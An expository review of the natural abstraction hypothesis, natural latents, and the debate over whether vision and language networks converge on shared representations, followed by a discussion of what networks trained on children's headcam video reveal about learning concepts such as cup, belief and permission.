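The claim about the world is that most of the detail in a system makes no difference far away from it, where "far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or separated by many intermediate causes. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but predicting how hard it will push on a piston takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature and the amount of gas. Collisions quickly scramble the remaining information about the molecules' positions and speeds. In an early test, Wentworth generated random networks of variables with simple linear relationships and picked two distant regions of 110 variables each. About three to ten dimensions captured the relationship between them, depending on how one counts.

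The hypothesis also claims that people's everyday concepts are these summaries. *Tree* would then stand for the few facts about a huge collection of atoms that are relevant to the rest of the world. Wentworth's random networks can't be used to test this claim, because people have no concepts for their parts.

Part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, including neural networks, will find the same summaries and use them internally. Good predictions alone would not confirm this, since two systems can make identical predictions using very different internal variables.

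If all three claims are true, aligning AI becomes easier. People care about trees, homes and other people, not particular arrangements of atoms. An AI with the same concepts would already contain representations that match what we mean, and engineers could look for them and use them to specify goals. Shared concepts alone would not make the AI safe, because a system with a perfect concept of a strawberry could still damage the kitchen while following an instruction to put one on a plate.

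### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the hypothesis into mathematics. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains what the parts have in common with a latent variable, which is something they infer instead of observing it directly. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

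The equation on the left, called mediation, means that once you know Λ, looking at one part gives you no more information about the other. The condition on the right, called redundancy, means that you can work out Λ from either part alone. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. The outcome of a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy.

When the gas in a container has settled to an even temperature, that temperature is approximately a natural latent for any two well-separated pockets of the gas. You can measure it in either pocket (redundancy), and once you know it, observing the molecules in one pocket doesn't help you predict those in the other (mediation). The position of a single molecule fails redundancy, because you can't determine it from the other pocket. Whether the gas is above freezing fails mediation, because even once you know that, measuring the exact temperature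 of one pocket still helps you predict the other.

The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation determines it. This is because anything the two parts have in common has to pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent is something they have in common. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information, possibly in different forms, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

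Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use a full record of *X*₁ as his latent, because it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if she could have worked hers out from *X*₁ alone. The same argument applies to *X*₂.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob make exactly the same probabilistic predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Two large models trained on the same data may come close, but a toddler and a physicist don't, and neither do a small network and a large one, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The agents must also divide the world into the same two parts, and each must have a latent that fully explains how the parts are related. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but many systems don't have even an approximate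 natural latent.

The theorem also doesn't show that Bob has Alice's concept. If his latent is a full record of *X*₁, it contains the temperature, but nothing in his mind has to correspond to temperature in particular. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will often use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and don't prove it. The claim about learners therefore depends mostly on experiments.

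Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation compares ways of storing the information in a set of observations as separate variables, like notes filed under different headings. A good system lets you answer a question about any small group of the observations without reading much irrelevant information. Eisenstat's main result is that if two systems both do this nearly as well as possible, they must contain roughly corresponding variables. This addresses how the information is organised, which the theorem on natural latents leaves open. Like that theorem, though, it compares descriptions of the same observations with the same probabilities.

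### What a biased coin shows about small samples

Redundancy depends on how much each part of the world reveals. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the two parts are two batches of flips. The flips are independent once you know the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because a batch gives an estimate of the bias, with a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}}$$

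for *n* flips. This is about 0.02 for 500 flips and 0.14 for 10. Two batches of 500 will nearly always agree that the bias is close to 0.7, whereas two batches of 10 could easily suggest 0.5 and 0.8. The bias is a good approximate natural latent for the large batches and a poor one for the small batches.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a similar case in bits. Carol starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits. With nine flips in each batch, the uncertainty is 0.55 bits and the guaranteed limit is 1.09 bits. That limit is uninformative, because there is at most one bit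 of uncertainty about the majority side to begin with.

Learners with little data can therefore disagree about something that is really there. If one learner sees only the first ten flips and another only the second ten, they may reach different estimates of the coin's bias without either making a mistake. More flips would bring their estimates closer together. How much data they need depends on the concept. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which you can tell from almost any small patch of a picture of it. But you can't tell much from a glance about how reliable its brakes are.

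### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell cite research on similarities between neural networks as evidence that different systems converge. The best-known argument of this kind is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that as networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, their embeddings approach a single shared model of reality, even if some networks train on images and others on text.

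This overlaps with Wentworth's claim about learners but is stricter, because it concerns the whole pattern of similarities in a network, whereas natural latents concern particular summaries. It is also narrower, because it does not include the claim that the shared model matches human concepts.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well across many tasks than across a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

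They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. A contrastive network learns to give similar embeddings to things that occur close together. With enough data, the similarity of the embeddings of *a* and *b* approaches

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where *P*(*a*,*b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If pictures and words each recorded every event in the world without losing anything, these probabilities would be the same for both, and an image network and a text network would learn the same similarities. In a test on colours, similarities computed from which colours appear together in images and from which colour words appear together in text both roughly reproduced the way people perceive colours.

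Real pictures and sentences lose information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example a reviewer suggested to Huh and colleagues. They accept that two networks can therefore agree only on what their data have in common.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using photographs of places, and found that models that did well on a range of other tasks were more alike than models that did badly. They then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model matched the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten expected by chance for the 1,024 pairs they used.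 They left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

### Whether agreement really grows with size

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two distortions. First, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares full tables of similarities, gives positive scores even to unrelated embeddings, and these scores rise with the embeddings' length. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

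To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer described their images, recomputed the best match, and repeated this many times. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. For example, if this threshold is 0.25 and a pair of networks scores 0.30, the calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things they place close together, but not on the exact distances between neighbours or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation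 hypothesis, after Plato's student.

Their conclusion about the overall layout may depend on the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the shuffled threshold closely follows whichever layer has the highest chance score. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the real score, calibration removes or even reverses the trend. They measured how consistently CKA rose with size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means that CKA rose with every increase in size, and −1 means that it always fell.

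| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best match, calibration never changed the direction of the trend. The loss of global convergence may therefore be partly an artefact of taking the best match. But this doesn't restore the original claim, because the trends also depend on how researchers prepare the embeddings, which usually includes trimming extreme values. Removing this step changed the trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Two of the families also have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. It remains uncertain whether larger networks' representations are more similar in any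 respect beyond nearest neighbours, and even the result for neighbours is less secure than the first correction suggested.

### How fine the agreement is

The test is fairly coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. If only one other picture shows a car, it will probably be the nearest neighbour of a car in both networks. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model.

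In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this on larger collections of pictures and captions. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million, where their single nearest neighbour matched only about once in a thousand cases. Agreement between two vision models, by contrast, persisted as the collection grew. The overlap between the vision and language models also stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but arrange the things within each category differently.

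Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test finer, and they think this explains at least part of the drop. In their own measurements, the size of the drop depended on which models they compared. As they increased a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Networks with the same design and data can therefore agree in fine detail, which makes the disagreement between vision and language models harder to dismiss as noise in the measure.

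It also matters whether researchers measure which items are related or how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement beyond immediate neighbours by connecting all 1,024 items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counting the links shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You, Jang and colleagues took this as evidence of global convergence. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, and a minimum spanning tree always includes those links, so the comparison is mostly another test of close neighbours.

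Agreement was much weaker when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. Under a moderate rule, a shared link counted for only 0.39 if the two models' distances differed by 10%. This reduced the overlap to 35% of its original value for the trees and 39% for nearest neighbours. The rise with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter, which is more informative than the lower scores because any such rule lowers them.

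Vision and language models differ in which things they place farther apart. If they put all the distances in the same order and only stretched them differently, the difference would be harmless, like using another scale for temperature. Shi and colleagues tested this by finding the order-preserving stretch that best turned one model's distances into the other's. It explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line conversion.

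Language models resemble one another more closely, but again mainly in broad outline. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 of them on sentences from the web. The distances that different models assigned between sentences had a correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Some of this drop is expected, because small distances vary less and reduced variation lowers correlations. The low correlation also doesn't contradict the finding that neighbour agreement grows with ability, since agreement can increase and still be low.

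Wu and Khosla also grouped sentences by linguistic properties. The correlation was 0.50 among paraphrases, 0.48 among unrelated sentences, and only 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. Agreement therefore extends to some finer distinctions if researchers choose them by meaning and not by closeness in a network's embeddings.

One correction raises the scores instead of lowering them. People who caption the same photograph mention different things, so a single caption is a noisy record of the scene, and even two networks with identical concepts would not match perfectly. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) used several captions per scene to estimate how much this noise lowers the scores. An estimate based on two captions predicted the agreement obtained by averaging up to 18, to within 0.004. The correction also changed the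 ranking of models. With single captions, a sentence encoder with only 22 million weights matched the vision model better than any language model with 7 billion weights did. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia models on video clips. Raw scores depend partly on how consistently a network treats different descriptions of one scene, so they understate how much the networks share, and ranking networks by them can give the wrong order.

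### What the evidence means for natural abstractions

These corrections weaken the Platonic hypothesis more than they weaken Wentworth's, because a shared model of reality should include the fine detail and the distances, while natural abstractions require only the same summaries. Two networks could both have a concept of *car* but arrange the cars within it in completely different ways. If networks share only summaries, we would expect roughly the pattern that Koepke and colleagues describe, with shared categories but different arrangements within them.

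The evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis is still indirect. Neighbour overlap shows that two networks often place the same things close together, but not that they contain a variable that meets the conditions for a natural latent. Agreement between networks also does not test whether humans share their concepts. That requires comparing networks with human judgments, and in those comparisons internet-trained encoders sort things into categories much better than they judge which categories are alike.

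Philosophers have raised a more basic doubt about what agreement between networks can show. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* treats it as a sign that networks are recovering the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls this inference unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions tests whether the agreement is due to chance, and the agreement on neighbours passes that test. But the test can't rule out that both networks rely on the same superficial cue, such as grass that appears both in photographs of animals and in their captions.

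### Objections to natural abstractions

Critics point out that even people, who have much the same kind of brain, don't all share the same concepts. Languages divide up the colours differently, and some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Traditional navigators in parts of the Pacific kept track of a voyage by imagining an island off to the side of their route and following how it moved against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. Rival schools within one science also use different concepts to describe the same events.

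Wentworth replies that the hypothesis allows different minds to use different natural abstractions. People who have never seen snow won't have the concept, and people who live with it may distinguish many kinds. The claim is that the available concepts have gaps between them. Someone may lack the concept *tree*, but there is no other natural concept that differs from it only slightly. This would explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples, since there would be only a few meanings to choose from.

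This reply defends a weaker version of the hypothesis. If many natural concepts are available, an AI could use a different selection from ours, as the navigators and the anthropologists did. Engineers would then have to check which ones it had learned. The reply also depends on there being gaps between concepts, which nobody has demonstrated for everyday concepts. Wentworth compares concepts to clusters of points on a graph, where different methods draw the boundaries slightly differently but find one of the same few groupings. This is convincing for well-separated clusters but less so for concepts such as *chair* and *stool*, which have no clear boundary between them.

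A related objection is that a concept may be natural only relative to a goal. *Weed*, for example, groups together plants that have little in common except that gardeners don't want them. Wentworth accepts that goals affect which concepts a mind uses, and that an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of trees. But he thinks the world determines which concepts are available to choose from, whatever the mind's goals.

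The objection is harder to answer when a mind can't keep all the relevant information. A perfect summary of a system is the same for everyone, but what a mind with limited memory can leave out depends on what it wants. A botanist and a carpenter might simplify the same forest in different ways. Concepts that people invent for their own purposes can still become natural in Wentworth's sense if enough people act on them. For example, anyone who wants to predict where fences will stand needs the concept of land ownership. Whether human values as a whole are natural in this way is a separate, harder question.

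The most important objection for the experiments is that the networks may agree because they learn from similar internet collections. Huh and colleagues raise a related objection. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and they tend to favour designs that run well on the same hardware, so their networks might become alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

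Some evidence suggests that the agreement doesn't depend on identical data. Huh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who used a simple learned connection to join part of a network trained on ImageNet's photographs to part of one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still worked well, but the early layers, which respond to things like edges, were easier to exchange than the later ones. The agreement between vision models that have seen no text and language models that have seen no pictures is also impressive. But a caption often describes what the photographer meant to show, so both networks could have picked up the same human choices. Headcam video allows a better test because most of it wasn't composed for an audience.

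## What child-scale training can and cannot show about the hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about learners in general, so researchers have to work out what it predicts for a network trained on recordings of a child's experience. If the world has a limited set of good summaries, the network should find some of them without labels, because a label only names a group that already exists. Networks trained on different children's recordings should form similar concepts, since different homes contain the same kinds of things. The network's design should matter little, provided it can learn. Where its concepts differ from people's, the differences should shrink with more training data.

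| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Another explanation for that result |
|---|---|---|
| Categories form without labels | Images stay grouped by room or lighting, however long the video | The training method rewards attention to backgrounds |
| Networks trained on different children agree | Each network groups common household things in its own way | Each network had too little video |
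| Design matters little | Different designs group the same video differently | Some designs need more data than others |
| Differences from people shrink with more data | Networks come to agree with each other but not with people | People's concepts also draw on touch, use and language |

A failure is hard to interpret. If a network doesn't learn *cup*, the concept may not be natural, or the training method may be too inefficient to find it in a few hundred hours of video. Children do learn *cup* from this kind of experience, but they may start with a built-in preference that the network lacks.

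### Too little data or the wrong design

One way to separate these explanations is to measure how disagreement changes as the data grow. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) divide an embedding into a signal that all networks share, a bias from the network's design and training, and noise from limited data. They compared language models with text encoders on common English words and found that the models agreed more about frequent words. The noise seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as the error does in the coin example.

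If the same rule held for headcam video, the disagreement *d* between two networks, each trained on *n* hours from a different child, would be roughly

$$d(n)=b+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *b* is the part that more video won't remove and *c* sets the amount of noise. Suppose *d* is 0.30 at 100 hours and 0.20 at 400 hours. Four times as much video halves the noise, so the noise must have fallen from 0.20 to 0.10, and *b* is 0.10. The formula then predicts a disagreement of 0.15 at 1,600 hours. If the measured value stayed at 0.20 instead, more video of the same kind would probably not help, and the cause would have to be the training method, the homes or the concepts themselves.

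Nobody appears to have published such a curve for networks trained on children's recordings. The square-root rule may be too optimistic for them, because thousands of frames from one kitchen are not independent samples. A low value of *b* would also be inconclusive, because two networks with the same design can make the same mistake.

### Agreement between networks trained on different children

In the most direct comparison so far, Orhan and Lake averaged the embeddings of the photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and reduced the averages to a two-dimensional map for each network. They then measured how well a linear formula could predict one network's map from another's, where 100% is a perfect prediction. On average, the maps of the networks trained on SAYCam matched the map of a network trained on adults' headcam video at 93.1%, and that of a network trained on YouTube clips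 at 90.4%. They also describe the networks trained on the three children's footage as consistent with one another.

These percentages are high, but a two-dimensional map of 1,000 categories keeps little except the broad groups. The networks also had the same design and training method, which may explain some of the agreement. Some may even come from shared weaknesses, such as relying on backgrounds. Networks trained on less of ImageNet rely more on backgrounds, and the SAYCam networks matched a network trained on 1% of ImageNet (91.4%) slightly better than one trained on 10% (90.6%).

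Vong and Lake found that networks can learn words from each of the three children's data, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the networks agree. Two networks that each get half of the trials right may succeed on different trials.

A better test would compare the networks' odd-one-out choices for objects that all the children had seen, photographed on plain backgrounds. It would also need several networks trained on the same child from different random starting points, to show how much they disagree by chance. This disagreement can be large. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), researchers raised chicks and simulated animals in matching environments that contained a single object. Most of the chicks learned to recognise their object from new viewpoints, but the simulated animals came to recognise objects in widely varying ways, even though their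 network designs were identical. If two networks trained on child S disagree as much as a network trained on S and one trained on A, the difference between the homes can't be the cause.

Much of this test would need no new training on video, because Orhan and Lake have released networks of three sizes for each of the three children, trained with three methods. Other researchers could use them to check whether changing the child or the training method makes more difference to a network's concepts.

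### Changing the design or the training method

In Orhan and Lake's tests, the model's design made little difference. Vision transformers scored about the same as a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and only the smallest transformer did worse. This fits the hypothesis, although the scores measure how useful the embeddings are, not whether different models' embeddings are alike.

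The training method mattered more. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* that networks trained on video learned more accurate and more robust object representations than networks trained on still images from the same recordings. The contrast is larger for motion. After training on the same children's video, BabyZWM tracked motion far better than V-JEPA2, though some of that gap comes from how the researchers tested each network.

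Comparisons with brains suggest that architecture matters too, especially when data are scarce. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) tested many networks for 14 properties of biological vision and found that architecture had the strongest influence on which properties a network showed. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that convolutional networks match activity in the visual system better than less constrained architectures do, particularly early in training and with little data, and that they have an advantage even before training.

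This is statistically expected, because a learner with few examples has to rely more on its built-in preferences. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the differences will disappear with enough data, but no result could count against that prediction unless they say how much is enough. A reasonable limit is about 12,000 hours, which is how long a three-year-old has been awake, because children of that age have many of the concepts in question. A network that still lacked those concepts after that many hours of good recordings would be a real problem for the claim that many kinds of learner find them. The whole BabyView dataset contains less than a quarter of that amount.

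### The child's choices, and video from other viewpoints

A model's success can be misleading too, because a child turns towards things that people find interesting. Headcam video may therefore already be partly divided into human categories, with toys in the centre of the frame and skirting boards at the edge.

Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, measured part of this effect. They tracked the eyes of 38 toddlers as each played with a parent and the same 24 toys, and cut a small square out of each headcam frame around the point where the toddler was looking. They also took comparison squares from the centre of the frame or from random points. They trained a network to give similar embeddings to squares that were close in time, then used a linear probe to identify the toy from its embedding. Guessing would be right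 about 4% of the time.

| Source of the squares | 14 degrees wide | Nearly four times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Where the toddler looked | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Centre of the frame | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Random points in the frame | 73.6% | 58.9% |

For the narrow squares, using the centre of the frame instead of random points added ten percentage points, and following the eyes added only 2.5 more. So most of the measured benefit comes from the direction of the head, which ordinary headcam video already captures. The network still did well with random points, but those points came from frames the toddler had aimed at the toys, so the experiment doesn't show what a learner could do without a child's choices. The test also measured recognition of particular toys, not categories.

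Video from cameras worn by animals might remove the human viewpoint. Bar, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2024) collected 84 hours of it in *EgoPet*, mostly from cats and dogs. A network trained on this video was right 68.4% of the time about whether an animal was interacting with something, compared with 64.8% for a network trained on Ego4D, a much larger collection of people's headcam video. The two networks scored 35.7% and 33.6% at identifying what the animal was interacting with.

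These networks can't show whether a cat's view leads to human concepts. They learned by imitating two other networks, one trained on ImageNet's photographs and the other on YouTube clips of people, so human choices about what to photograph and film influenced their training. The animal videos also came from TikTok and YouTube, where people post the interesting moments. A clean test would be to fit cameras to pets for months, train a network from scratch on everything the cameras recorded, and compare it with one trained on a child's view in the same home. Footage from a robot moving through the home at random would be even better, because it wouldn't favour anything that mammals care about.

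In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three identical DINOv3 networks from scratch on 10 million images each. One set contained ordinary photographs. The other two, satellite images and microscope images of cells, were far from the human viewpoint. They then used each network's activity to predict the brain responses of people looking at photographs. Training on any of the three sets improved the predictions, so some visual features seem to be useful for almost any kind of image. But ordinary photographs gave the best predictions in most brain regions, including the early visual areas.

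This result suggests that convergence on simple features such as edges is weak evidence for convergence on everyday concepts. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a network that has seen only satellite images has had no opportunity to learn *cup*, and testing it on ordinary photographs put it at a further disadvantage. In the same study, a large network trained on 1.7 billion photographs matched early visual areas soon after training began but took much longer to match later ones. It reached half of its final overall match after processing about 800 million images, including repeats. Two of the BabyView encoders that Frank and colleagues trained had processed only about 102 million frames, also including repeats, so some of their weakness could come from too little training as well as from the video.

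A different kind of experiment would train the same network in simulated homes where the usual links between features no longer hold. For example, half the "animals" could have wheels, and furniture could move by itself. If the hypothesis is right, the network should learn the groupings that are useful in that world. If it still separated animals from furniture as people do, the grouping would come from the network's design or the test. No experiment of this kind appears to exist for child-scale video.

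### Human categories in the words, tests and image alterations

Parents' speech raises a similar problem, because a parent who calls three different objects "cup" has already grouped them. CVCL's success with words therefore shows that a network can link human categories to images, but not that it would have formed those categories on its own. Networks trained only on images avoid this problem during training, but not when researchers test them.

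The tests contain human categories too. If a network formed 1,000 groupings of its own and 26 of them matched the categories labelled in child S's video, it would score perfectly on those 26, and the test would not measure the other 974. Using CLIP to name a network's units doesn't solve this, because CLIP can only assign words that people use.

A better approach would be to identify a network's own features before comparing them with human concepts. Bangachev and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each embedding from a few features chosen from a large set. The features often agreed across models better than the original embeddings did. Researchers could apply the method to networks trained on different children, find the features they share, and only then ask people what the images matching each feature have in common. Shared features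 that people couldn't name would be evidence for natural concepts that are not human ones.

DINO's image alterations introduce assumptions at an earlier stage, because engineers chose them to help networks recognise objects in photographs. Orhan and Lake point out that cropping resembles what happens when the eyes move, so infants may experience something like some of these alterations. Masked autoencoders need only cropping and flipping, but they did worse than DINO in the same tests. The extra alterations may explain part of DINO's lead, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

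### Hidden help from internet-scale models

Many "child-scale" experiments also use models trained on internet-scale data at some stage. How much this helps varies greatly, and for some uses researchers can put an upper bound on it.

Frank and colleagues trained each word-learning network for 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on labelled photographs from 117 other categories. Choosing one of 20 versions conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, which could raise a score slightly but couldn't teach a network what 60 kinds of object look like. They also used Gemini to select about 172,000 of 1.69 million pairs, and that selection could convey up to 800,000 bits about which words match which pictures. Accuracy was 88.8% with this filtering and 81.6% without it, although even for the unfiltered result Gemini had removed the videos that were mostly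 not in English.

Automatic transcription seems to have given Vong and Lake's network little unfair advantage, since the network did no better than the original CVCL did with human transcripts. Vong and Lake also used CLIP to choose the examples that determined when training stopped, which reduced 6,888 utterances to 932 for child S. The original CVCL was trained successfully without this step. The effect of using CLIP to choose test images is harder to assess.

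Raviv and colleagues replaced the families' voices with synthetic speech, which may have helped the network much more. Training the same network on the original recordings would show how much the synthetic speech contributed.

The off-the-shelf image encoder helps the model most. Frank and colleagues openly use it to separate word learning from visual learning, so their best result is not evidence that a child's experience produces the visual categories.

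### Two readings of the results

Supporters of the hypothesis can point to how much networks learn from little data. A few weeks' worth of one child's video is enough for a network to form rough groups such as animals and vehicles without labels, and the Zero-shot World Model learned to separate objects from their surroundings using 132 hours of video from one child. The recordings were blurred and repetitive, and nobody arranged them to teach these categories. If the groups were arbitrary human inventions, it would be surprising if a network found them under such conditions. On this reading, narrower concepts are missing because they need more examples or a better training method.

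Sceptics can point out that the networks do far better when their vision encoder is trained on images from the internet. People took and selected those images, so the encoder may have learned human categories from them. Evolution may also supply what the recordings lack. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists several abilities that chicks develop after seeing only one object, including recognising it from new viewpoints and keeping track of it when it is hidden. Machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to learn to recognise objects.

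An inherited visual system would not by itself refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because evolution may have found the same useful summaries that a learner would. But it would weaken the prediction that very different learners find those summaries from experience alone. Chicks and humans also have common ancestors, so similarities in their vision may be inherited from those ancestors rather than found independently.

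For narrow categories such as *cup*, the existing results fit both readings. For broad groups, they favour the supporters' reading, because those groups emerge in models trained on different children's video, even in modest amounts. To test the two readings for narrow categories, researchers could train encoders on increasing amounts of children's video, up to about 12,000 hours, and give each encoder the same word-learning test. If accuracy approached the 81.6% that Frank and colleagues obtained with internet-trained vision, a lack of data would explain the earlier shortfall. If accuracy levelled off far below that with several different training methods, human selection of images or evolved structure would become the more likely explanation.

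## Concepts of minds, harm and norms

Most tests of networks trained on recordings of children's experience use things a camera can film, such as cups and cats. Researchers who want AI to act as people intend are more concerned with concepts like *person*, *goal*, *belief*, *harm*, *permission*, *fairness* and *honesty*. If a woman asks an AI agent to sell her car, the agent has to know what she is trying to achieve, avoid giving the buyer false beliefs, and recognise which decisions she hasn't authorised it to make. Without these concepts, it would need a separate rule for every case.

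### Why "allowed" is harder to learn than "ball"

When parents say "ball", a ball is at least sometimes in view, and CVCL learned many such words from ten to a hundred uses. But a video frame doesn't show beliefs or permissions. A toddler who takes a biscuit with permission looks just like one who takes it without, because the difference is what a parent said ten minutes earlier. Fairness depends on how much everyone else got. Harm depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, so a vaccination and a jab with a pin differ in harm even though they may look alike and make the child cry in the same way.

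Some of these concepts are easier to see than others. A person has a recognisable outline, but a goal shows in how someone moves over several seconds. CVCL learned from single frames, and the Zero-shot World Model learned from pairs of frames less than half a second apart, an interval too short to show most goals.

The words around "allowed" are more informative than the accompanying picture. A language model can learn that "allowed" occurs with phrases like "not until after dinner" and "ask Mummy first". But opposites also occur in similar contexts. If a network grouped "allowed" with "forbidden", the grouping would reflect the topic of rules but would be useless as a guide to what the rules permit.

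### What children understand, and when

Infants form expectations about goals in their first year. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The experimenters then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand went left again, to the bear, so they apparently expected it to reach for the ball in its new place. In another experiment, 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight.

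It is less certain that infants judge how people treat each other. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 10-month-olds tended to reach for a puppet that had helped another puppet get the toy it wanted. But when many laboratories jointly repeated a well-known experiment of this kind, infants chose the helper no more often than they would by chance.

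Children begin to talk about minds later. The psychologists Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman studied transcripts from CHILDES and found that children talk about what people want by about age two, and about what people think and know by about three.

Psychologists test the understanding of false beliefs with a short story. A character puts a toy in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. Most three-year-olds predict that the character will look where the toy really is. From about four or five, most children correctly predict that the character will look in the original place. Some experiments that measure infants' looking behavior suggest that 15-month-olds already expect this, but other laboratories have had trouble replicating several of these experiments.

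Children also enforce rules from an early age. In experiments by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, three-year-olds learned a new game and then protested when a puppet played it wrongly, even though the mistake did not harm them.

The SAYCam recordings stop by age two and a half, and the BabyView transcripts used for language models stop by three. Children that young understand a good deal about goals but usually fail the standard false-belief test, so the same failure in a network trained on these recordings would not show that it learns differently from a child.

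### What children hear and see about minds and rules

Parents often ask questions like "Do you want more milk?" with the milk in view, and the child's response shows what "want" means. "Think" is harder to learn this way because a sentence like "I think it's in the kitchen" mostly expresses doubt about where something is and doesn't draw attention to a state of mind. Parents also teach permission without naming it, by saying "not yet" or "that's your sister's". Counting words like "allowed" and "fair" would therefore underestimate how much children hear about rules.

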